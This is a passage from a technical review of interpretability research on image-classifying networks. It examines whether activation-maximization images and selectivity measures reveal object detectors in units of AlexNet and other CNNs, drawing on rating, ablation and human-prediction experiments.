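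The question is also ambiguous for polysemantic units, which have more than one preference. The instructions asked whether participants could identify "multiple examples" of an object, while the researchers describe the question as whether the images had an object in common. If half of a panel shows dogs and the other half shows cars, a participant could reasonably answer "yes" to the first version and "no" to the second. Even those who answered "yes" might have named different objects. Polysemantic units could therefore get fewer "yes" responses, fewer matching names, or both, even when each half of the panel is recognisable.

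The results for output units suggest how often the procedure misses an object. All 995 units had learned to signal a named ImageNet class, but only 59.3% reached the threshold, so about 405 did not. Raters unanimously answered "no" for one of these, the "toy store" unit, perhaps because a shop full of small, colourful things has no single object that repeats.

We can use this miss rate to roughly adjust the hidden-layer figures. If hidden units that stood for objects passed as often as output units do, the 11 conv5 filters that passed would imply a total of about 11/0.593 ≈ 19 such filters, or 7% of the layer. For fc6, it would be about 5%. Accounting for units that passed by luck would lower these estimates. Even after adjusting for misses, recognisable objects would be rare in both hidden layers.

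The mixture of panels may have affected the answers too. About 30% of each list came from output units, and these received well over half of the "yes" responses. After seeing a panel full of obvious drinks or birds, a participant may set a higher standard for a vague one. Lists with only hidden units would show whether people see more objects in those units' panels when there are no clearer panels to compare them with.

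### Lenient names and strict labels

The rules for matching names were generous. Gale and colleagues placed green peppers and apples in the same broad class for unit 319, though they are different foods that share a colour and a rounded shape. The people matching the names also compared them directly with the class labels, so they knew which answer would count as a success. Coders who didn't know the labels could have grouped the names first and compared the groups with ImageNet's classes afterwards.

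The 95.4% overlap for output units might be lower with less lenient matching, though probably not by much, since the researchers describe most matches as obvious. Lenient matching makes the low figures for hidden layers more convincing, because the overlap was small even with broad categories. The names for conv5 filters overlapped by only 34.1% with the class of the most activating photograph, and no name matched the class with the highest average activation. For filter 183, which everyone associated with dogs, that class was "monitor".

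The conv5 and fc6 rows are less certain than the rest of the table. The conv5 figures are based on about 11 filters, which is why one of them has an error of 14.4 points. The fc6 error of 5.9 points is slightly too large for an average of 23.3% over 63 units, because the error could then be at most about 5.4 points. The fc6 comparison probably used fewer units, but the paper does not explain which ones it left out.

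A mismatch can also occur when raters read the images correctly. Someone who correctly identified a unit as a face detector, for example, would have had no ImageNet label to match. The same study measured the units' responses to photographs to address a separate question, whether the units with recognisable images are selective for what people see in them.

### Would other pictures have given a different answer?

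Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has few interpretable units in its hidden layers. The ratings directly support a narrower claim, that this generator, with these settings, produces recognisable images for few hidden units. To reach the broader conclusion, we have to assume that the generator would have produced an image of an object if the unit responded most strongly to one.

The output units support this assumption only in part. Their results show that the searches and the raters can do well in the same network, so the low figures for hidden units aren't due to a general failure of the method. But the generator was trained on ImageNet photographs, which show the classes that the output units stand for. That training included many whole goldfish, but did less to make the generator draw an isolated fin or a mixture of two animals clearly. Some of the gap between 71% and 21% may therefore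 reflect what the generator draws well. On the other hand, the generator draws from fc6 codes, so it should have suited fc6 if it suited any hidden layer, yet the fc6 units did no better than those in conv5.

The generator would have to fail very often to explain the whole result. Suppose half of the 256 conv5 filters stood for whole objects. Only 11 of those 128 filters, or about 9%, would then have passed, compared with 59% of the output units. Such a low pass rate seems unlikely for filters that respond to a whole object as an output unit does. It is more plausible for filters that respond to part of an object, such as a dog's muzzle, because the generator might surround the muzzle with a jumbled body that raters don't recognise.

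The researchers could have tested this with panels of natural images. The main experiment contained only synthesised images, although an example screen in the instructions used ImageNet photographs. A second group of raters could have answered the same question about a panel of the 100 photographs that most activate each hidden unit. If people often named an object in the photographs but not in the synthesised images, the generator would be a likely cause. However, photographs nearly always contain objects, and some objects would recur in a panel by coincidence. Panels of randomly chosen photographs would show how often that happens.

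Another useful control would be panels that the generator produces from random codes, with no unit guiding it. The generator tends to produce object-like pictures, and people readily see animals in vague shapes, so the "yes" rate of about 21% in both hidden layers might be close to the rate for such pictures whatever the unit. If random codes gave a similar rate, most of the isolated "yes" responses would not be evidence about AlexNet. If the rate were near zero, many of the disputed panels would probably contain a trace of something that the unit responds to.

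## Does a recognisable image mean the unit detects that object?

Every rater saw "dogs" in the images for conv5 filter 183, but that does not make the filter a dog detector. A detector has to respond to nearly all dogs and to little else. An AM image excites a unit as strongly as possible, or as near to that as the search gets, but whether the unit is a detector also depends on which ordinary photographs excite it moderately or not at all.

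Two units can respond most strongly to the same image and still respond differently to other images. If activation maximization produced the same picture of a retriever for both, raters would label both units "dogs". But one unit might respond strongly to every dog and to nothing else, while the other might respond more strongly to carpets than to most dogs.

### Grandmother cells and object detectors

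Researchers disagree about how selective hidden units are, partly because they set different standards. The strictest standard is the "grandmother cell", a unit whose responses to one category never overlap with its responses to anything else. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist on the team that ran the rating study, had earlier found such units with other colleagues in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Gale and colleagues recount that these networks modelled human short-term memory, and that one hidden unit was perfectly selective for the letter "j". Such units appeared when the network had to remember several words at once, but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers argues that overlapping patterns for several words would blend into an ambiguous mixture, and that using separate units avoids this. An image classifier handles one picture at a time,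 so on this theory it does not need grandmother cells.

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) used a looser standard. The researchers trained a network with AlexNet's architecture to classify scenes, then showed crowd workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit. The workers typed in a theme the regions shared and marked any that didn't fit. About 60% of the units in each layer had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the regions. Many of these themes were colours, textures or parts of objects, but the later layers had more units for whole objects, such as lamps. The researchers called these units object detectors and noted that the network had been trained without object labels.

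In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that a unit's selectivity for a class hardly predicted how much the network depended on that unit. They warned that activation maximization might therefore mislead.

These groups studied different networks with different measures, so their conclusions were hard to compare. Gale and colleagues therefore applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet. They ran ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 233 filters in conv5, 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7.

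### Measuring selectivity

Let A be a class, such as Monarch butterflies. Precision, in the version Gale and colleagues used, is the share of the 60 most activating photographs that belong to A:

precision = (photographs of A among the top 60) / 60

They took the class with the highest share. This only approximates the earlier study's measure, because workers in that study could choose any theme, and here the theme must be an ImageNet class. A unit that responds to legs could score well in the earlier study but badly here.

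Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, is the measure that Morcos and colleagues used. It compares averages:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A)

where μ_A is the unit's average activation for photographs of A and μ_¬A its average for all the others. A is the class with the highest average. The result is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if only photographs of A activate the unit.

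Recall at perfect precision is a graded version of the grandmother-cell standard:

recall at perfect precision = (photographs of A that activate the unit more than every photograph outside A) / (all photographs of A)

A grandmother cell scores 1.

Informedness depends on a threshold. Recall is the share of A's photographs above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other photographs below it. Then

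informedness = recall + specificity − 1

A unit that ignores the class scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. Gale and colleagues report the highest value over all classes and thresholds.

The four measures can give very different results. Suppose 5 photographs in a set of 100 show butterflies, and they give activations of 10, 9, 6, 2 and 0. Of the other 95, one gives 8, four give 3 and 90 give 0. Because the set is so small, precision is calculated over only the top 3 photographs.

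| Measure | Invented example | AlexNet unit fc6.1199, for Monarch butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2/3 = .67 | .98 |
| CCMAS | (5.4 − 0.21)/(5.4 + 0.21) ≈ .92 | .92 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 2/5 = .40 | at most .05 |
| Maximum informedness | .80 + .95 − 1 = .75 | .82 |

CCMAS is high in the example even though one butterfly photograph doesn't activate the unit and another activates it less than several photographs outside the class do. Most photographs outside the class don't activate it at all, so their average activation is tiny, which pushes the score towards 1. A unit that responded to a single butterfly photograph and nothing else would have a CCMAS of 1.

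High CCMAS scores were common in AlexNet. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units scored above .9, but only 14 had a precision above .9. No unit was a grandmother cell. The highest recall at perfect precision was .08, for unit fc7.255, so at least one photograph from another class activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarch butterfly photographs did. One mislabelled photograph could cause recall this low, but Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the photographs above the threshold to come from other classes.

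### A butterfly unit that misses most butterflies

Unit fc6.1199 counts as a Monarch butterfly detector by the standard of 75% precision, because 59 of its 60 most activating photographs show Monarchs. Those 59 are only 4.8% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs, and the rest are spread over the unit's whole range. The highest activation is 95, but the average for Monarchs is about 39, and 72 Monarch photographs give exactly 0. A person who looked only at the top photographs, or at an image synthesised to exceed them, could not tell how widely the unit's response to Monarchs varies.

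The unit is still informative about butterflies. Its activation is zero for 596,734 photographs, about 83% of the total, but for only 5.8% of the Monarchs. Labelling a photograph a Monarch whenever the unit responds would give a recall of .94, a specificity of about .83 and an informedness of .77, close to the best value of .82.

Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarch butterflies than in other classes. This would explain both results. Photographs with a lot of the feature would nearly all show Monarchs, but a Monarch seen from an unusual angle might lack it, and many other things might have a little of it.

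### Names and classes

A rougher check is to compare the raters' names for the recognisable units with the class of each unit's most activating photograph. In both hidden layers the two usually did not match, so someone who relies on the name could be wrong about even that photograph.

For filter 183, the name fitted the top photograph, a retriever, but not "monitor", the class with the highest average activation. Both can happen in the same unit. To use invented numbers, if a fifth of the retriever photographs gave an activation of 50 and the rest gave 0, retrievers would average 10. If every monitor photograph gave 15, monitors would have the higher average, even though the strongest activations came from retrievers. An image can therefore show what activates a unit most strongly but misrepresent its usual activity.

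Gale and colleagues conclude that a recognisable image does not imply high selectivity. Their evidence supports this, because they found no highly selective units in the hidden layers, even among those with recognisable images. Recognisability could still be informative about selectivity, since the 63 fc6 units whose images most raters recognised might be more selective than the rest of the layer. The main results do not include a unit-by-unit comparison of the ratings with informedness to test this.

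### Is "no object detectors" the right verdict?

Gale and colleagues go further and conclude that deep convolutional networks for classifying images do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They report a "false alarm rate" above 99% for unit fc6.1199 at the threshold that maximises informedness. The rate was also above 99% for the unit with the highest informedness (.91), and the lowest rate for any unit was 96%.

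In their methods section, they define the false alarm rate as the share of photographs outside the class that exceed the threshold, which equals 1 − specificity. With an informedness of .82, this rate can't be more than .18. The 99% figure must instead be the share of photographs above the threshold that come from other classes, as they explain in the results section.

That share depends heavily on how rare the class is. Gale and colleagues don't give the recall and specificity behind the .82, but .90 and .92 would produce it. The calculation is then:

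- Monarchs above the threshold: 0.90 × 1,241 ≈ 1,117
- other photographs above the threshold: 0.08 × 720,295 ≈ 57,624
- share from other classes: 57,624 / 58,741 ≈ 98%

Only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch, so if a unit had nothing to do with butterflies, 99.8% of the photographs above its threshold would show something else. Monarchs make up about 1.9% of the photographs above this unit's threshold, eleven times their share of the whole set. If the set had equal numbers of Monarchs and other photographs, and recall and specificity stayed the same, 92% of the photographs above the threshold would show Monarchs.

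(The true share for this unit must be slightly below 99%. Because 72 Monarchs give zero, recall can't exceed .94, and an informedness of .82 then allows at most 98.7%. The difference is too small to affect the argument.)

Maximising informedness also favours a low threshold for a rare class. Recall and specificity count equally in the formula, so wrongly accepting another 1% of the other photographs, about 7,200 pictures, lowers the score by the same amount as missing 12 Monarchs. A usable butterfly detector would need a higher threshold.

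Gale and colleagues treat what counts as an "object detector" as partly a matter of terminology. One reasonable standard, in their view, is that some threshold should give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, which means recall and precision both above one half. At a recall of .90, this precision would require a specificity above .998, far higher than the .92 in the example. A higher threshold might do better, but their measures include recall at 100% and 95% precision and not at 50%, so the published scores don't directly show whether a unit meets this standard.

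These measures can also make a good detector look poor when the class labels are narrower than the object it detects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 equally common classes are breeds of dog, and a unit responds equally to every dog and to nothing else. Measured against any one breed, this perfect dog detector has an informedness of .90, and 99% of the photographs above its threshold come from other classes. Its precision is also very low, because many breeds share the top 60. Gale and colleagues present similar scores as evidence against detectors. Narrow labels can't explain the Monarch unit's scores, since tens of thousands of other photographs exceed its threshold and ImageNet's few other butterfly classes contain only several thousand. But comparison with one breed at a time is the wrong test for a filter such as 183, whose images all the raters called "dogs".

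ImageNet also gives each photograph a single label, although most photographs contain several things. If a bus detector responds to a bus in a street scene with the label "traffic light", the measures count this as an error. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, avoid the problem with images in which people have labelled regions for nearly 1,200 concepts. Their method marks the places where a filter's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the places where a concept occurs:

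IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

A filter counts as a detector for a concept if the intersection over union (IoU) exceeds .04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share 8 pixels. Zhou and colleagues say that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the method is better suited to comparing networks than to showing that a particular unit detects buses.

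Gale and colleagues examined the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in GoogLeNet trained on objects, GoogLeNet trained on scenes, and VGG-16 (another deep classifier) trained on scenes. For ImageNet's three bus classes, the units' precision was 0, .27 and .53 respectively. The first unit had no buses among its top 60 photographs. Unlabelled buses might explain some of these failures, but probably not so many. Still, a few selected units are weak evidence about deep networks in general.

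There is good evidence that none of the hidden units tested in AlexNet comes close to identifying an ImageNet class by itself. Showing that no hidden unit detects any kind of object would also require tests against broader categories and parts. The evidence also leaves open how much the network relies on its partly selective units.

### What happens when researchers remove a selective unit?

A common way to find out whether a network uses a unit is ablation, which means fixing the unit's activation at zero and measuring how much worse the network performs. Morcos and colleagues did this with networks for handwritten digits, for the small CIFAR-10 images and for ImageNet, to test whether removing more selective units did more damage. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity (measured by CCMAS) and damage was only .095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −.428, so removing more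 selective units tended to do less damage, mostly because of the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters was no more harmful than removing others. The researchers noted that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as textures or parts, so the results might not extend to units that respond to those features.

They had measured damage across all classes together, which can hide severe damage to a few. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed conv5 unit 115 from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. The photographs that activated this unit most showed beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Averaged over 365 classes, these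 two losses lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will look large partly by chance, but Zhou and colleagues also removed random combinations of units and found that the drops were less concentrated on particular classes. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

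The study confirmed that selective units matter no more than others for overall accuracy, but found that removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class. A simple classifier given each unit's selectivity for every class correctly predicted the worst-affected class in 38% of cases on networks it had not been trained on, which is far above chance with 365 classes.

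Gale and colleagues accept this result but deny that it makes the units object detectors. They seem right, because a unit can help the network recognise bedrooms without responding to most beds. But the losses show that partly selective units matter to how the network classifies some scenes, even if none of them detects an object reliably.

Later studies gave mixed results. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, others only for particular classes and some for none. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) report in *Selectivity considered harmful* that one group found selectivity seemed beneficial when it removed many units at once. This suggests that several units can serve the same function, in which case removing one does little damage even if that function is essential.

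Leavitt and Morcos also point out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They changed the training instead, by adding a term to the error that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

Selectivity here is essentially CCMAS, averaged over the hidden units. A negative α discourages it and a positive α encourages it. Lowering the average selectivity from .35 to .22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% in ResNet18, a deeper network than AlexNet, on a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, removing nearly all of another network's selectivity lowered its accuracy by about 2 points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested.

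A network might satisfy the new term by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combination in each layer. Its selectivity also fell as they penalised selectivity more strongly, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In those late layers, where researchers most often report object detectors, the networks may therefore have kept information about classes in a form that no image of a single unit would reveal.

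Based on this work, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a distraction when trying to understand how networks function. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports, however, that class selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data). Units could therefore be selective because selectivity helped the network early in training, even if the finished network could do without it.

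An existing network may rely on its selective units even if another network can learn to classify without them. For understanding AlexNet itself, the accuracy it loses on particular classes when units are removed is more relevant than the accuracy of a network trained differently. But Morcos, Zhou and their colleagues related the damage to how units responded to photographs, not to whether people recognised the units' synthesised images. A direct test would be to remove, one at a time, the 11 conv5 filters whose images most raters recognised, and see whether accuracy falls most on the classes that match the raters' names. For filter 183, those would be the dog breeds.

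## Do the images help people predict a unit's responses?

The raters in the AlexNet study had to say whether they saw an object, so clear textures and patterns did not count. In another test, which requires no naming, a person looks at the images made for a unit and then says which of two photographs activates it more. The researcher checks the answer by running both photographs through the network, so nobody has to decide whether "apples" and "green peppers" count as the same thing. Someone who learns nothing from the images will be right about half the time.

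Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict a unit's responses in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They included real photographs that excite the unit most as a simple baseline, and were surprised that these helped people more than the AM images did.

### The forced-choice experiments

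The network was Inception V1, and the AM images were made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, without a generator network. The search maximised a unit's average activation over its whole feature map.

In each trial, two photographs called query images appeared in the middle of the screen. One excited the unit strongly and the other gave it a very low activation. Nine reference images with very high activations for the same unit appeared on one side, and nine with very low activations appeared on the other. The reference images were either all synthetic or all natural. Participants chose a query image, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned whether they were right.

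Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could to get an upper bound on how much the images help. They took the photographs from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the strongly exciting query was always among the 110 or so that excited the unit most.

Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. They judged 45 units from all nine of the network's main blocks, with synthetic references, natural references and no references. The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and covered 80 randomly chosen units, 20 of which had also been in the first experiment. It dropped the condition without references and varied how many reference images people saw.

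Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later repeated the comparison online with 260 paid crowd workers and reported the results in an appendix to *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* The table gives the share of correct answers, with margins of two standard errors.

| Experiment and references | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine high and nine low | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
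| Second experiment, nine high and nine low | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
| Second experiment, one high | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |
| Online repeat | 65% ± 3 | 84% ± 3 |

Without references, participants in the first experiment were close to 50%, so they must have learned something from the reference images. To see how much, suppose that a person either knows the answer or guesses. If they know it in a fraction k of the trials, their accuracy is

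k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

In the first experiment, this gives 64% known answers with synthetic references and 84% with natural ones. In the second, it gives 44% and 82%. The split between known answers and guesses is only rough, because real participants also have hunches that are better than a guess. Under this split, the 19-percentage-point gap in accuracy in the second experiment corresponds to a 38-point gap in known answers, because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy.

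People did better with natural references every time, but their score with synthetic ones varied a lot. It fell from 82% in the first experiment to 72% in the second, which is more than the margins of error. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were hand-picked for being interpretable, but they can't explain the whole fall. If people had scored 72% on the other 36 units, they would have needed 122% on those nine to average 82%. The second experiment used mostly different units and some different kinds of participants, and the online workers had less practice. The evidence that synthetic images helped is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much.

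Extra reference images helped more when they were photographs. Going from one high reference to nine high and nine low ones raised accuracy by 18 points with photographs and by 8 with synthetic images. One possible reason is that nine photographs differ in most respects, so whatever they share stands out. The low references also let some people answer by ruling out the wrong photograph.

### Experts, hand-picked units and confidence

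Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than lay people, but found no significant difference (p = .44). With 10 people in one group and 13 in the other, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Both groups did better with natural references. The researchers told the lay participants only that a "computer program" had favourite images and that they should find another favourite, so the experiment shows that people can do the task without knowing anything about neural networks. This makes sense, since the task is to match pictures.

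A common worry is that researchers publish their clearest AM images. In the first experiment, people did slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones. The difference was not significant for synthetic references (p = .18) or natural ones (p = .59) alone, but it was for the two combined (p = .035). So hand-picking may have a small effect on prediction. The experiment didn't measure how much hand-picking improves the look of a published figure, so that effect could still be large.

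People's correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with synthetic references, and people gave the highest confidence rating much more often with photographs.

Borowski and colleagues showed participants the AM images for three units next to photographs that excited the same units, and asked them to rate how intuitively the AM images explained the photographs, from −100 to +100. The ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral, even though all three units came from the hand-picked, supposedly interpretable ones. After the second experiment, the average had risen significantly for only one of the three units. In interviews, a few participants called the AM images exhausting to understand, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable than further thought.

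### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

A person can choose correctly between two photographs without knowing what excites the unit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that excite it most will probably show birds, and therefore also beaks, claws and blue sky. A participant who sees nine photographs of birds will pick the query image with a bird, whether the unit responds to feathers or to beaks.

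AM images are supposed to remove this ambiguity. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this claim in a 2021 study, using the same network and the same kind of AM images. They reasoned that people who know what causes a response should be able to predict the effect of interfering with that cause.

1. Take a photograph that excites the unit very strongly.
2. Cover part of it with a plain square and measure the activation for every possible position of the square.
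3. Keep the copy with the highest activation and the copy with the lowest.
4. Show a participant both copies and ask which one excites the unit more.

Both copies show the same bird, with a square covering a different part of each, so recognising a bird no longer helps. The participant has to judge whether covering the beak or the wing would change the unit's response more. The square was 90 pixels wide and hid about 16% of the 224 by 224 pixel image. There were no low references, so participants couldn't rule out the wrong answer by comparing it with them.

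The researchers tested 18 units, two from each of the nine blocks, with ten photographs per unit. They recruited 323 crowd workers and, after excluding those who failed checks on attention and effort, analysed 50 in each of five conditions. Each worker answered 18 main trials, and saw one of these sets of references:

- nine AM images
- nine of the photographs that excite the unit most
- five such photographs and four AM images
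- nine such photographs, blurred everywhere except in the patch that excites the unit most
- no references.

Workers who saw AM images answered 67% ± 4 of the trials correctly (the abstract gives 68%). Workers in the three conditions with photographs scored between 66% and 67%. Workers without any references scored 60% ± 3, and only this condition differed significantly from the others. Over 18 trials, scoring 67% instead of 60% means about one more correct answer.

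Two rules that ignore the references did nearly as well. One chooses the copy in which the square hides less of the main object, and the other chooses the copy in which the square covers the more uniform area, such as plain sky. Each was right about 63% of the time. (Three of the researchers had judged which object was the main one. Taking their majority vote would have raised the first rule to about 70%, but a vote of three people usually beats one person, so 63% is the fairer figure to compare with individual workers.)

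Carelessness among the crowd workers doesn't explain the low scores. Two of the researchers, who knew exactly how the task worked, did all the trials and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers.

These results count against the claim that AM images give people a much more precise idea than photographs do of what makes a unit respond, but they can't exclude a small advantage. The margins of error are 4 points for AM images and 3 to 5 for photographs, so the difference is uncertain by 5 or 6 points.

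The task may also have been too hard for any reference images to help much. Even the partly blurred photographs, which showed people exactly which patch mattered most in each reference, did not raise the score above 67%. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a square of fixed size can't always cover precisely the part that drives the response. Workers tended to do better when the two copies produced very different activations, and in some trials the activations were close. Accuracy also varied by unit. It was near or just above 50% for most units and clearly below 50% for one, but much higher for a few, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. An average over the 18 units can hide a benefit for the easy ones, although most individual units had similar scores across the five conditions.

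The workers agreed only moderately about which copy to choose. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa did not exceed 0.40 in any comparison, and the workers who saw AM images agreed relatively little. The researchers suggest that people are more used to photographs and so take more similar information from them. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) later used the occlusion task to test a newer method.

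### Was the comparison fair?

Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that natural references have an unfair advantage when the query images are also natural. The natural references and the correct query came from the same ranked list of photographs, so they could share a background, a camera angle or a kind of scene. The AM images shared none of these with the query, and they almost always activated the unit about ten times as strongly as the photographs did.

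The researchers tried to remove the difference in activation by stopping the search once an image activated the unit about as much as the photographs did. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. With this method, anything people recognise in the finished images appears only at activations far above those of the photographs.

They reply that people mostly want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs, so natural query images are the right test. They add that supporters of AM images often see an advantage in letting the search leave the range of natural images, because this should show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, AM images should have helped with natural photographs as well. Geirhos and colleagues also take natural inputs as the standard, noting that researchers present AM images as explanations of how units respond to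 such inputs. They found that AM images excite mostly different units from photographs in the middle layers, which suggests one reason why people learn less from AM images.

The reply is convincing if the goal is to predict which photographs will excite a unit. If feathers and beaks nearly always occur together, a person who confuses them will still predict most responses correctly. The reply is less convincing if the goal is to understand why the unit responds. Online workers with natural references scored 84% when choosing between different photographs, but only 66 to 67% in the occlusion task, where they chose between two copies of the same photograph. Workers with AM images scored 65% and 67%. The advantage of photographs disappeared once a general resemblance between the references and the query could no longer help.

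This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tasks also differed in their units, their references and probably their difficulty. Class matching is unlikely to explain the 84%. The references in the occlusion study seldom had the same ImageNet label as the query photograph, and the researchers had selected the photographs in much the same way for both tasks. But a shared setting, or a broad category such as "bird", could have helped people. A more direct test would use photographs in which things that usually occur together appear apart, such as a feather duster in a kitchen and a bird with its feathers out of view.

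The 2023 study extended the first task to nine networks, with 84 units from each and at least 63 participants per network and condition. Photographs helped people more than AM images for every network on which the researchers tested both. They made no AM images for vision transformers, a newer kind of network, because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so. People did better with AM images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from an ordinary one, which supports the earlier impression that adversarially trained networks yield clearer images.

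For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then drew the query images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. These images still excited the unit strongly, since only about 13,000 in a set of 1.3 million photographs would excite it more. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and fell close to 50% with synthetic ones. In these two networks, AM images helped people recognise the photographs that excited a unit most, but were almost no help with photographs at the 99th percentile.

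People also had trouble telling when the AM images had misled them. High-confidence answers were more often correct than the others for almost all of the networks when people saw natural reference images, but for two networks at most when they saw AM images.

Some researchers have since stopped using AM images for this purpose. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) cites these experiments as its reason for instead using the photographs that most strongly activate each unit. It also replaces the human participants with a model that imitates their choices.

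### Predicting without naming, and naming without predicting

People could predict a unit's responses from its images without consistently seeing an object in them. An accuracy of 72% or 82% can therefore be consistent with the finding that fewer than 5% of AlexNet's hidden units give images that people consistently see as an object. The studies also used different networks and different ways of making the images, and neither tested both prediction and recognition on the same images.

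To choose between two photographs, a person needs only one visible difference that matches the reference images. If the AM images are full of orange curves and one photograph is mostly orange, the choice is easy, even though a careful rater would say that the images show no object. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study reported using colours, edges, repeated patterns, line directions and small objects. The easiest units seemed to respond to clear parts of objects or to shapes, such as round rather than angular ones. For some other units, the researchers said they were surprised that participants had chosen the right photograph and didn't know how the participants had done it.

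Only ten people judged each unit in the first experiment, so results for single units need some caution. For one unit in an early layer, the photographs clearly differed in whether their stripes were horizontal or vertical, but the AM images did not show this clearly. Seven of the ten participants still answered correctly with the AM images. If all ten had guessed, at least seven would have been right about 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the AM images conveyed the direction of the stripes.

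The scores for single units also show that photographs are not always the better guide. For one unit, only four of ten participants were right with synthetic references, while nine were right with natural ones. For another, more participants were right with synthetic references than with natural ones. It seemed to the researchers that the references that failed were too varied for people to see what they had in common.

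A name can fail to help people predict a unit's responses because it describes only the strongest one. Suppose again that a fifth of retriever photographs excite a filter strongly and the rest not at all, while every photograph of a monitor excites it moderately. If a person sees a retriever in the filter's AM images and has to choose between a photograph of a retriever and one of a monitor, they will pick the retriever and be wrong four times out of five. If the researcher uses only the most exciting photographs as correct answers, the same person will nearly always be right. People can therefore score well on extreme photographs and still have a poor understanding of how the filter usually behaves.

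For AlexNet's Monarch butterfly unit, fc6.1199, a name would be more useful. The unit responds at least a little to 94.2% of the Monarch photographs and gives exactly zero for 82.8% of the others. If someone always chose the Monarch over a random photograph of something else, they would be right at least

0.942 × 0.828 ≈ 78%

of the time. But if both photographs show Monarchs, the name gives no reason to choose either, although their activations may differ widely. To predict that difference, a person would have to know which feature of the butterfly the unit responds to.

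## Do newer image constraints help on deeper networks?

Researchers developed most of the methods described so far on AlexNet, CaffeNet or Inception V1, and their images get worse on deeper networks. Newer methods fix the strength of an image's fine and coarse detail, match the image to features of real photographs, or search with a diffusion model. The resulting images look more realistic, and some of these methods also help people predict the responses of output units better, but there is much less evidence for hidden units.

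### Why the older methods break down

The method in *Feature Visualization* treats an image as a sum of waves and boosts the coarse ones, so that the search favours broad shapes over fine noise. It also shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random. According to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and no number of them is enough for modern architectures.

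Fel and colleagues used the older method to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more fine detail than ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not see this with LeNet or VGG, and they suggest that boosting the coarse waves stops working when a network is too deep. Their measurement doesn't show that depth is the cause, because a vision transformer differs from VGG in much more than its number of layers.

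On deeper networks the search may also fail to find strong stimuli. Görgün and colleagues studied 90 hidden units of ResNet-50 and compared synthesised images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. With the older method, the synthesised image activated the unit more than the photograph did in only about 31% of pairs. But in Inception V1, AM images typically activated units about ten times as strongly as photographs did. A ResNet-50 unit's image may therefore be unclear because the search stopped well short of the maximum. Görgün and colleagues ran the older method themselves as a baseline for their own, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

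### MACO fixes the magnitudes and searches over phases

Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, starts from the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of striped waves of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is the strength of its contrast, and a phase φ, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. Together they form one complex number,

z = r · exp(iφ)

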